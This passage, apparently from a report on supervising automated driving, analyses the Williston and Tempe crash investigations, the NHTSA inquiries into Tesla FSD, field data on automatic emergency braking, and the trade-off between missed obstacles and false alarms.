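A more realistic experiment would take far more driving time. Giving 76 drivers half an hour of reliable automation each takes 38 hours. Giving them 100 hours each before a single failure would take 7,600 hours and still produce only 76 observations.

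## Crash investigations: objects missed by car and driver

Driving on public roads includes the long, uneventful hours that experiments lack, but investigators mostly learn about drives that ended in a crash. In the United States, the NTSB studies a few crashes in depth and makes recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, looks for defects across whole fleets and can order recalls. Their best investigations are detailed enough to show whether the machine, the driver or both went wrong.

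### Williston, Florida (2016)

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on a divided highway near Williston at 74 mph (119 km/h). Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was steering and controlling the speed. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the road, and the car hit its trailer, killing the car's driver.

Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007* reports from the car's data that automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver neither braked nor steered. NHTSA estimated that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. To stop in time at that speed, a driver braking at 6 m/s² has to start 2.8 seconds before the car would otherwise hit an obstacle. The driver therefore had about four seconds to notice the lorry and react, compared with two and a half in the motorway example.

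The machine's failure was partly due to its design. Automatic braking systems of that period were meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and NHTSA considered a vehicle crossing the car's path to be beyond their expected abilities. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter at the time that the car's radar ignored anything that looked like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. If so, that choice may have contributed to the miss, but Musk's explanation was not an official finding.

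According to EHS Today (2017), the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation.

The crash belongs in the "both wrong" row of the joint-outcome table, but the car's record of the driver's actions can't show whether he saw the lorry. He may never have looked up, or he may have seen it and waited for the car to brake, as some drivers on the Swedish test track seem to have done.

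In March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and into a crash barrier at about 70 mph. The car gave no warning and did not brake automatically. The driver took no action either, and the NTSB concluded in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

### Tempe, Arizona (2018)

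Investigators know far more about what the software registered in Tempe, because the test car recorded this in detail. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental system meant to eventually drive by itself. During tests, an operator in the driver's seat had the same job as a supervising driver.

Just before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes the road as dry and lit by street lamps. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its sensors first detected her. The table follows the timeline in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

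| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
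| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Starts to slow down and sounds an alert |

The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away, and braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped it in about 32 metres. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian and did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

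The changing labels made that prediction harder. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to measure movement, it predicted that the vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. At a normal walking pace, Herzberg would have moved more than five metres sideways between the first lidar detection and the moment the software recognised the danger. Comparing her positions would have shown that she was approaching the car's lane, whatever her label. But the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the investigation, as quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

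After the software detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber's engineers called "action suppression". According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, they had added the delay to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator a chance to take over. IEEE Spectrum describes the system as alerting the operator during this second, but in the NTSB's timeline the alert sounded only at the end of it, a fifth of a second before impact, which was too late for anyone to respond.

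When the delay began, the car could no longer stop in time, but braking at 6 m/s² from that moment would have reduced its speed at impact from 39 mph to about 23 mph, leaving roughly a third of the energy. (This ignores the short time that brakes need to reach full force.) Uber had also programmed the software to slow the car only gradually and alert the operator when full braking could not prevent a collision.

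The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash for the investigators. The NTSB reports in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

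According to NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, Uber prevented the test system from making emergency stops "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber relied on the operator to intervene instead.

Reducing false alarms left more misses for the supervisor to catch, as in the theory section's calculations. Uber had also recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The remaining operator had to watch an uneventful road at night for long periods, which the vigilance experiments suggest people do poorly.

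Police determined that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and started braking after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. An attentive person and the machine would therefore have made different errors here, but the difference did not help because the operator was not watching.

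The Tempe crash also belongs in the "both wrong" row, but it was not strictly a joint miss, because the machine had detected an object for more than five seconds. According to Transport Topics, the NTSB listed six probable and contributing causes, including Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk at night, probably while impaired by drugs.

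### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's current investigations concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that also drives on town streets. In March 2026, the agency upgraded an inquiry into FSD crashes in poor visibility to an engineering analysis (EA26002), an advanced stage that often comes before a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

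FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. The investigation is about this software. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. These silent misses were particularly dangerous because the system did not detect that its own view was impaired.

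NHTSA's public documents contain much less about what FSD detected. The agency writes that Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and that in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The documents do not make clear whether this also happened in all nine listed crashes.

They contain even less about the drivers. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had become too difficult for FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The drivers may have been looking away, or watching but unable to see through the glare or dust themselves. Because neither the car nor the driver prevented the collision, these crashes probably belong in the "both wrong" row, but the public record does not explain why the drivers failed.

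Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

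In 2024, Tesla also made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing its chime. A driver looking at the road or at a phone could easily miss a silent alert. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still recognised the need to intervene.

Its letter also asks how Tesla has reduced false braking in poor visibility since April 2023, and whether this changed how often the system missed real hazards. It requests the thresholds used in the visibility warnings, and counts of correct and incorrect detections. These figures could show whether Tesla, like Uber, reduced false alarms in a way that relied more on the driver. NHTSA sent the letter on 2 July 2026, the same day it closed an older inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, as reported in Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles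 over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Tesla's position

Tesla requires drivers who use FSD to be fully attentive at all times, and states in a footnote on its website that FSD does not make the car autonomous. By Tesla's account, then, the driver is responsible for noticing fog and any objects in it.

Tesla's public statements have often given a different impression. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more automation than FSD has. Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while using one version, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In 2025, NHTSA had already questioned Tesla about a feature that seemed to recommend FSD when the driver might be unable to supervise continuously.

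These statements could affect safety. Drivers who have read that FSD works in all conditions may expect the car to act, as nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track did. But the public documents do not show whether the drivers in the nine crashes had seen any of these statements.

Much of Tesla's defence is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of one response, so no public version exists. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions in the July 2026 letter, including those about false braking and the details of each crash. NHTSA appears not to have closed the investigation or announced a recall by early December 2026.

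### Red lights and oncoming lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into FSD, this time about breaking traffic laws. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In most of the incidents, cars drove through red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

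Six of the crash reports involve red lights, and at least some of these cars had first come to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem. Some drivers complained that the car had failed to detect the signal correctly or had displayed the wrong colour.

A watching driver can see a red light that the car has missed, but may still brake too late because they expect the car to stop, as drivers do with a missed obstacle. If the car waits at the light and then pulls away while it is still red, the driver can feel the error but has little time to correct it. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the driver starts braking at 6 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, the car stops about 3 metres past where it was waiting. If the driver takes 3 seconds to start braking, the car travels 12 metres, which could put it in the path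 of crossing traffic.

An unexpected move into an oncoming lane may leave the driver even less time to react. NHTSA is therefore investigating whether some of FSD's actions prevent the driver from supervising effectively. If the car acts too quickly, even an attentive driver with perfect vision may be unable to correct the error.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and 4 media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asks Tesla to reconstruct each crash from 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to report what the system perceived, what it planned to do, what it showed the driver and what the driver did. It also has to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. If the answers are reliable, one could place each crash in the joint-outcome table much more confidently.

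Tesla's search for relevant incidents was slow. In January 2026, it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could process about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). It expected to then analyse only ten confirmed incidents a week. NHTSA granted another extension in March. In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that Tesla and NHTSA had held a series of meetings. The inquiry appears to have still been open in early December.

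### What crash records leave out

Investigators usually learn about a car's error only when the driver failed to prevent a crash. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous errors a car makes, investigators will probably hear only about the other one. If drivers caught only half, there would be 50 times as many crash reports, but each report could look just like the ones in the first case. Even a long series of reports like those from Williston and Tempe therefore can't establish how often supervision works, or how much the errors of people and machines overlap.

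Complaints from drivers fill only a small part of this gap. Of the 58 incidents in the traffic-law inquiry, 44 (76%) did not lead to a crash. This share does not measure how often drivers prevented one, because some cars may have run a red light uncorrected and met no traffic. Companies have to report certain crashes, but a driver who brakes in time has little reason to contact the government, so most corrected errors probably never reach NHTSA.

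Judging the risk from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars also requires knowing how far those cars drove with FSD in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD, with other driver assistance and by hand, but not for mileage in poor visibility, so even a complete answer would not be enough to calculate whether FSD crashes more often in fog than people do.

The count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, describes numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes.

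The fact that FSD was engaged shortly before a crash also does not show that it caused the crash. For its low-visibility investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the last 15 seconds before it. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 450 metres in that time, so the driver may have been in control for most of the approach. In July 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported a case in which the driver had overridden FSD. Such a crash may not involve a machine error that the driver failed to catch.

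More recent fatal crashes are even harder to classify. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports the same about another death, but the public record of that crash omits important details. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described similar redactions in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. These articles may cover some of the same crashes, so adding their numbers together could count a crash twice.

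Crash records seldom show whether recognition or planning failed. A car that drives through a stop sign may have missed the sign, or may have detected it and planned the wrong response. This matters because the laboratory comparisons measured recognition. A driver, who sees differently from the car, may notice a sign it missed, but correcting a bad plan depends more on noticing the car's movement in time.

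Tempe is an exception because investigators had a record of the software's labels and predictions. An end-to-end network may not keep such a record. Tesla might be able to report what the car displayed to the driver, but that may not be the information that controlled the car.

### Company safety comparisons

Tesla argues that FSD makes driving safer, and publishes figures on how far its cars travel between crashes. It compares the distance when driver assistance is in use to the distances for manual driving and for US traffic in general. These figures include uneventful driving, which crash investigations leave out, but they have other problems.

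Comparing crash rates with and without driver assistance can be misleading, mainly because people use it on different roads from those they drive by hand. Suppose there are 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 in towns, whether or not the system is on. If 90% of the miles with the system on are on motorways, the crash rate with it will be 0.65 per million miles. If only 30% of the miles driven by hand are on motorways, the rate without it will be 1.55. The system will seem more than twice as safe even though it makes no difference.

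A fair comparison would also need similar cars, drivers, weather and definitions of a crash. Teslas are newer than the average American car and more likely to have automatic emergency braking. People may also switch driver assistance off when the road becomes difficult, so some of the most dangerous miles count as manual driving.

In a statement included in NHTSA's letter, Tesla said that its fleet covers half a million miles every three and a half minutes, and concluded that FSD can safely handle any strange situation, however rare. A fleet that drives about 200 million miles a day will certainly encounter many rare situations. But the total includes cars that people are driving by hand, and the mileage doesn't show whether FSD handles those situations correctly.

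Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its driver together. Suppose one system makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and its drivers catch 99% of them, while another makes 10 errors and its drivers catch 90%. Both would have one crash per million miles. But if the drivers of both systems became less attentive and caught only 80% of errors, the first would have 20 crashes per million miles and the second would have two.

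A low crash rate with a supervising driver is therefore poor evidence that the car needs less supervision. To find out whether it does, a company would have to record how often drivers corrected the car and estimate what would have happened if they had not. Drivers also take over because they are impatient or want to change route, so not every intervention prevents a crash. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks for details of every low-visibility crash, but not for the number of low-visibility errors that drivers corrected.

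## Field data on automatic braking: crashes prevented and needless stops

Automatic emergency braking backs up the driver by braking when the driver doesn't. Carmakers have sold millions of similar cars with and without it, so researchers can compare their crash records to estimate how often it catches hazards that drivers miss. Owners' complaints also give a rough idea of how often it brakes for nothing. Crash records can't show how often supervising drivers correct their cars, because there is no similar fleet without such drivers for comparison.

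### Rear-end crashes

The newest figures come from the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by US insurers. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), the institute reported in March 2026 that property damage claims were 13% less frequent for cars with automatic emergency braking. These claims cover many kinds of crash, including some that braking for an obstacle ahead could not prevent.

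The effect is much larger when only rear-end crashes are counted. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) comes from a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. It combined equipment records for 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49.1% less often than cars without it. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reduction was 55.3%. These results are compatible with a 13% drop in all claims, because a 49% cut in rear-end crashes would produce that drop if such crashes caused a little over a quarter of claims.

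The system also seems to have improved. The reduction in rear-end crashes grew from 44% with older generations to 53% with newer ones, so about 16% fewer of these crashes still happened with the newer systems.

These percentages estimate how often the machine succeeds when the driver would otherwise have crashed, which is close to the quantity missing for supervising drivers. But every car with emergency braking in the PARTS data also had a collision warning, so drivers prevented some of these crashes by braking after an alert.

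### What can bias the comparison

Cars with emergency braking might be driven further than cars without it, or on different roads. PARTS accounts for this with quasi-induced exposure, a method that uses a type of crash the system should not affect to measure each group's exposure to traffic. If cars without the system have 1,000 rear-end crashes for every 1,000 of these control crashes, and cars with it have 509, the estimated reduction is 1 − 509/1,000, or 49.1%. If the equipped cars are driven twice as far in similar traffic, both of their counts double and the estimate stays the same.

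The method depends on the choice of control crash. Researchers often use crashes in which the car was struck from behind. This would overstate the system's benefit if careful drivers are more likely to buy it, because they hit fewer cars even without it but get hit about as often as anyone else. PARTS adjusted for conditions such as the driver's age and the weather, but carefulness is harder to measure.

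False alarms could distort the result too. Suppose emergency braking prevents 45% of crashes in which the equipped car hits the one ahead, but its needless stops make the car 5% more likely to be struck from behind. A study that used struck-from-behind crashes as its control would estimate a reduction of about 48%, so the harm from false alarms would make the system look more effective than it is.

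An opposite bias makes automatic braking look less effective than it is when switched on. The PARTS data show whether a car left the factory with the system, but not whether it was on at the time of the crash. If one driver in ten had switched it off, a measured reduction of 49% would mean a reduction of about 55% among the rest.

### Pedestrians and darkness

The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and less certain. PARTS found 8.5% fewer injury crashes in which the front of a car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle. The reduction was 7.9% for moderate or worse injuries and 10.0% for fatal or serious ones, but there were too few crashes to conclude that the effect varies with severity. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* had reported a 9% reduction. It used the same vehicle data, so the two results don't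 independently confirm each other.

An older study, *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), found a larger benefit, with 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. It came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), another insurer-funded body. PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters, whom some systems may detect less well, but this may not explain the whole difference. Together, the studies suggest that the system prevents between about one in twelve and one in four of these crashes, compared with about half of rear-end crashes.

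IIHS found no difference in pedestrian crash rates between cars with and without pedestrian braking on unlit roads at night. If a fifth of the crashes in its data had happened in those conditions, the reduction elsewhere would have been about 34%. This is consistent with the detector tests, in which misses were much more common at night. People also see poorly in the dark, so drivers most need help where the system is least able to provide it. Crash data can't show whether the system failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them too late to stop.

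The 2022 result describes cars that are now fairly old, and IIHS has since added night tests to its ratings. But NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, emergency braking still had trouble consistently avoiding contact in low light and at high speed.

### The cost of needless stops

Nobody keeps a full count of unwanted braking. A driver who is startled but doesn't crash may never report it, and one who is hit from behind may be unable to prove why the car braked. The best public figures come from NHTSA's defect investigations.

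The largest inquiry into emergency braking concerns about three million Honda CR-Vs and Accords. According to Carrier Management (2024), there were 2,876 complaints when NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints directly. Across all sources, it counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might be related.

Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limitations. Many owners wrote that dealers could not reproduce the braking or said it was normal. NHTSA (2025) describes the same responses in a separate inquiry into the Honda Insight and Passport.

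| Inquiry | Cars | Reports | Reports per 1,000 cars | Alleged crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord, emergency braking | about 3 million | 2,876 | about 1 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, emergency braking | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, cruise control and driver assistance | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |

These rates depend heavily on how easy it is to complain and how much publicity a problem gets, so they are a poor guide to which cars brake needlessly most often.

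The crash counts still help in weighing the two errors. If one car in 200 would rear-end another vehicle each year without emergency braking, halving that rate would prevent about 7,500 crashes a year among three million cars. Even if false alarms had caused 4,700 crashes over several years, 100 times the 47 alleged, the system would have prevented more crashes than it caused. A badly tuned system would still be inexcusable, since a better one might prevent the same crashes with fewer needless stops.

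False alarms also do indirect harm if they make people stop using the system. Honda owners sued over needless braking, and some said they had stopped driving their cars, although a button turns the system off. In April 2026 the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* reported that a jury had found for Honda, which had argued that a system can be imperfect without being defective.

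Suppose a carmaker lowers the braking threshold so that the system prevents 55% of rear-end crashes instead of 49%. If the extra false alarms lead a fifth of drivers to switch the system off, it will prevent only 44% across the fleet, less than before the change.

### The Tesla inquiry

The Tesla inquiry covered adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and FSD, which control the car's speed during normal driving, though it is often described as a case about emergency braking. When NHTSA opened it in February 2022, the agency had 354 complaints and estimated that 416,000 cars were affected. NHTSA (2022) lists no crashes or injuries. The number of cars later rose to 695,000.

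In a typical complaint, according to NHTSA's closing document of 29 June (NHTSA, 2026), a car travelling at motorway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes.

Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 m/s², slightly harder than the firm braking in the motorway example. If the driver behind does not react, the gap shrinks by about 7 metres in that time. This is alarming but manageable at a following distance of 60 metres, and much more dangerous at 15 metres. NHTSA identified no collisions and concluded that the braking had not reduced following distances enough to cause one.

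Some of the complaints and field data corresponded with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the unexpected braking. Reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the inquiry because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

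Reports fell enough that the updates probably helped, but it is unclear by how much, because complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity. One peak followed a 2021 recall over false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking, and another followed the opening of the inquiry. Owners may also have got used to the braking, or stopped using the system on roads where it happened.

### Whether fewer needless stops meant more misses

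NHTSA's closing document does not report whether the updated cars missed more real obstacles. Tesla may have trained the network to better distinguish shadows from vehicles, which would not necessarily have increased misses. Or it may have raised the braking threshold, which in the theory section's example cut unwanted braking by 78% but almost tripled the misses.

The lack of crashes in this inquiry does not help decide between these explanations. Investigators were looking for crashes that followed unexpected braking, whereas a crash caused by a miss would involve too little braking and belong in a different inquiry. NHTSA's request for figures in its low-visibility investigation is important because it covers both errors, but Tesla's answers are not public.

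There is better evidence that emergency braking systems now miss less often. Besides the PARTS result, IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of 30 recently tested vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in a harder, higher-speed test. A year earlier, only three of the first ten small SUVs tested had passed it. But neither source measures how often the same cars brake needlessly, so some of the improvement could have come from a lower threshold for braking.

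A carmaker could settle the question for its own cars by comparing records from before and after an update. It would need to count both how often drivers overrode unexpected braking and how often they had to brake hard for something the car had ignored.

### A standard for both errors

US carmakers first adopted emergency braking under a voluntary commitment with a modest standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph. A car slowed from 25 to 15 mph still has 36% of its original kinetic energy at impact. Nearly all new US cars and light trucks now have emergency braking, and many systems far exceed the commitment's standard.

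Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, is much stricter. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the car must warn the driver and brake when a collision is imminent, at speeds from 10 to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and from 10 to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, it must stop without touching the target. Some of the pedestrian tests are run in the dark. The car must also tell the driver if a fault or a blocked sensor prevents it from meeting the standard.

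The standard limits false alarms with two further tests. The car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes in the road in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. The system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 m/s²) in either. These tests cover well-known causes of false alarms, especially for radar, but they can't show how often a car brakes needlessly on real roads. To show with 95% confidence that a system brakes needlessly less than once per 100,000 km, a tester would have to drive about 300,000 km without a false alarm.

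Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that NHTSA estimates the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. Those deaths are about 1% of US road deaths. The share is presumably small partly because most new cars would have had some form of emergency braking anyway.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main trade group, objected that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The objection has some physical basis. To stop from 40 km/h at 9 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, a car must start braking 0.6 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. From 100 km/h, it must start 1.5 seconds before. Steering around a car takes roughly a second at either speed. At 40 km/h the system can therefore wait until it is too late for the driver to steer clear, but at 100 km/h it may have to brake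 when an attentive driver is about to change lanes. The driver would experience this as a false alarm even though the obstacle was real.

The Alliance also asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let cars pass if they succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. A car that stops in time in 95% of runs would almost always pass under that rule, but would complete seven runs without contact only 70% of the time. The Alliance argued that it was unrealistic to demand no contact, since even the best car in NHTSA's tests had touched the target in some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA refused both requests, and would not allow a button just for turning emergency braking off. It pointed out that one car it had tested could meet the requirements and cost less than the average new car. In an IIHS test at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run had risen from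 10% to 56% in one model year.

The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The agency had been more optimistic two years earlier. In the proposal, NHTSA also asks for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests it does not consider the existing evidence sufficient.

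The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the same government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA finalises the change.

### Why a car that drives itself needs a lower threshold

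It is acceptable for an emergency system to miss many obstacles because somebody is already driving. If it fails to brake, the driver is usually no worse off than in a car without it, but every false alarm creates a new danger. The system can also wait until the obstacle is close and the evidence is strong. These are all reasons to set a high threshold for braking.

The same threshold would be dangerous in a system that drives all the time. Suppose that people driving by hand fail to brake for 10 of every 100,000 obstacles, and that an emergency system misses a fifth of obstacles, independently of the driver. Together they fail to brake for two of the 100,000. If the same detector drives the car, it misses 20,000, and the supervising driver has to catch 19,998 of them to keep the car as safe. If drivers caught 72%, as they did on the Swedish test track, they would miss 5,600. They would do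 better with obstacles that were visible for longer, but they would be unlikely to catch the 99.99% required.

A detector that missed only 1% of obstacles would still leave 1,000 for the supervising driver, who would have to catch all but two. A system that drives all the time therefore has to brake on weaker evidence than an emergency system does, which causes some additional false alarms. It can make them less harmful by braking earlier and more gently. The inquiries fit this pattern. The Tesla systems produced far more reports per car than Honda's emergency braking but no known crashes, although differences in reporting may explain much of the gap.

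Complaints about needless stops push carmakers to set a higher threshold for braking. Uber similarly wanted to avoid false alarms when it programmed the braking delay in its Tempe car.

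## Trials of designs that help the driver or check the machine

Adjusting the braking threshold to reduce misses causes more needless stops. To reduce uncaught misses without adding needless stops, a carmaker can make the car miss fewer objects, make its misses overlap less with the driver's, or make the driver more likely to act in time. Researchers have tried designs of each kind, mostly on still images and in simulators, but few of the trials measured whether drivers caught more of the car's errors.

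### Training networks to see more as people do

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of a picture that people and networks rely on. The human data came from an online game in which players revealed the regions they thought a partner would need to recognise the picture. For each network, the researchers calculated how strongly every pixel influenced its answer. They then scored how closely those pixels matched the regions people relied on, with 100% meaning that a network matched people as closely as two groups of people matched each other.

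The best of 84 networks scored 38% for how closely the image regions it relied on matched those people relied on. The most accurate network labelled 85.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly but scored only 22% for this match. The researchers then retrained four networks with an added penalty for relying on different regions from people. One, a vision transformer, raised its match score from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Two others made similar gains, while the fourth became more human-like but barely more accurate.

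In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained networks to judge which objects are similar more as people do. An ordinary network may group a lizard with plants because of its colour and texture. The researchers trained a "teacher" network on people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, used it to label many more sets of three, and trained other networks on those labels. When the pictures came from broadly different categories, the networks' agreement with the majority human choice rose from 36–57% to 66–69%, compared with 33% for guessing.

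The retrained networks also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, the collection of natural adversarial images. Their uncertainty became more human-like too. Its correlation with how long people took over the broad comparisons rose from almost zero before the training to about 0.5 afterwards.

Both methods can therefore reduce a network's errors on photographs. But the results don't show whether people found the remaining errors easier to foresee, or whether they were more likely to make the same errors. Both effects are plausible. If a network is uncertain about the same pictures as a person, the person can better predict its errors from how hard a picture seems, but is also more likely to be wrong when the network is.

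The table shows how much harm the second effect could do, assuming that an attentive driver can see 80% of the objects that the car misses before human-like training and 60% of those it misses afterwards.

| Driver's chance of acting in time | Share of machine misses uncaught before | Share uncaught after | Fall in machine misses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 46% | 39% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 14% |
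| 10% | 92% | 94% | 2% |

The disadvantage of human-like errors is greatest when the driver is attentive. If the driver rarely acts in time, almost any reduction in the car's misses is worth having, even if the remaining misses are ones the driver would also make.

Easier prediction could make up for some of the loss. In the middle row, the driver's chance of acting in time would have to rise from 50% to 67% to keep uncaught misses at their old level. Prediction can also help when neither the car nor the driver has seen an object yet, because a driver who expects trouble in fog can slow down before anything appears.

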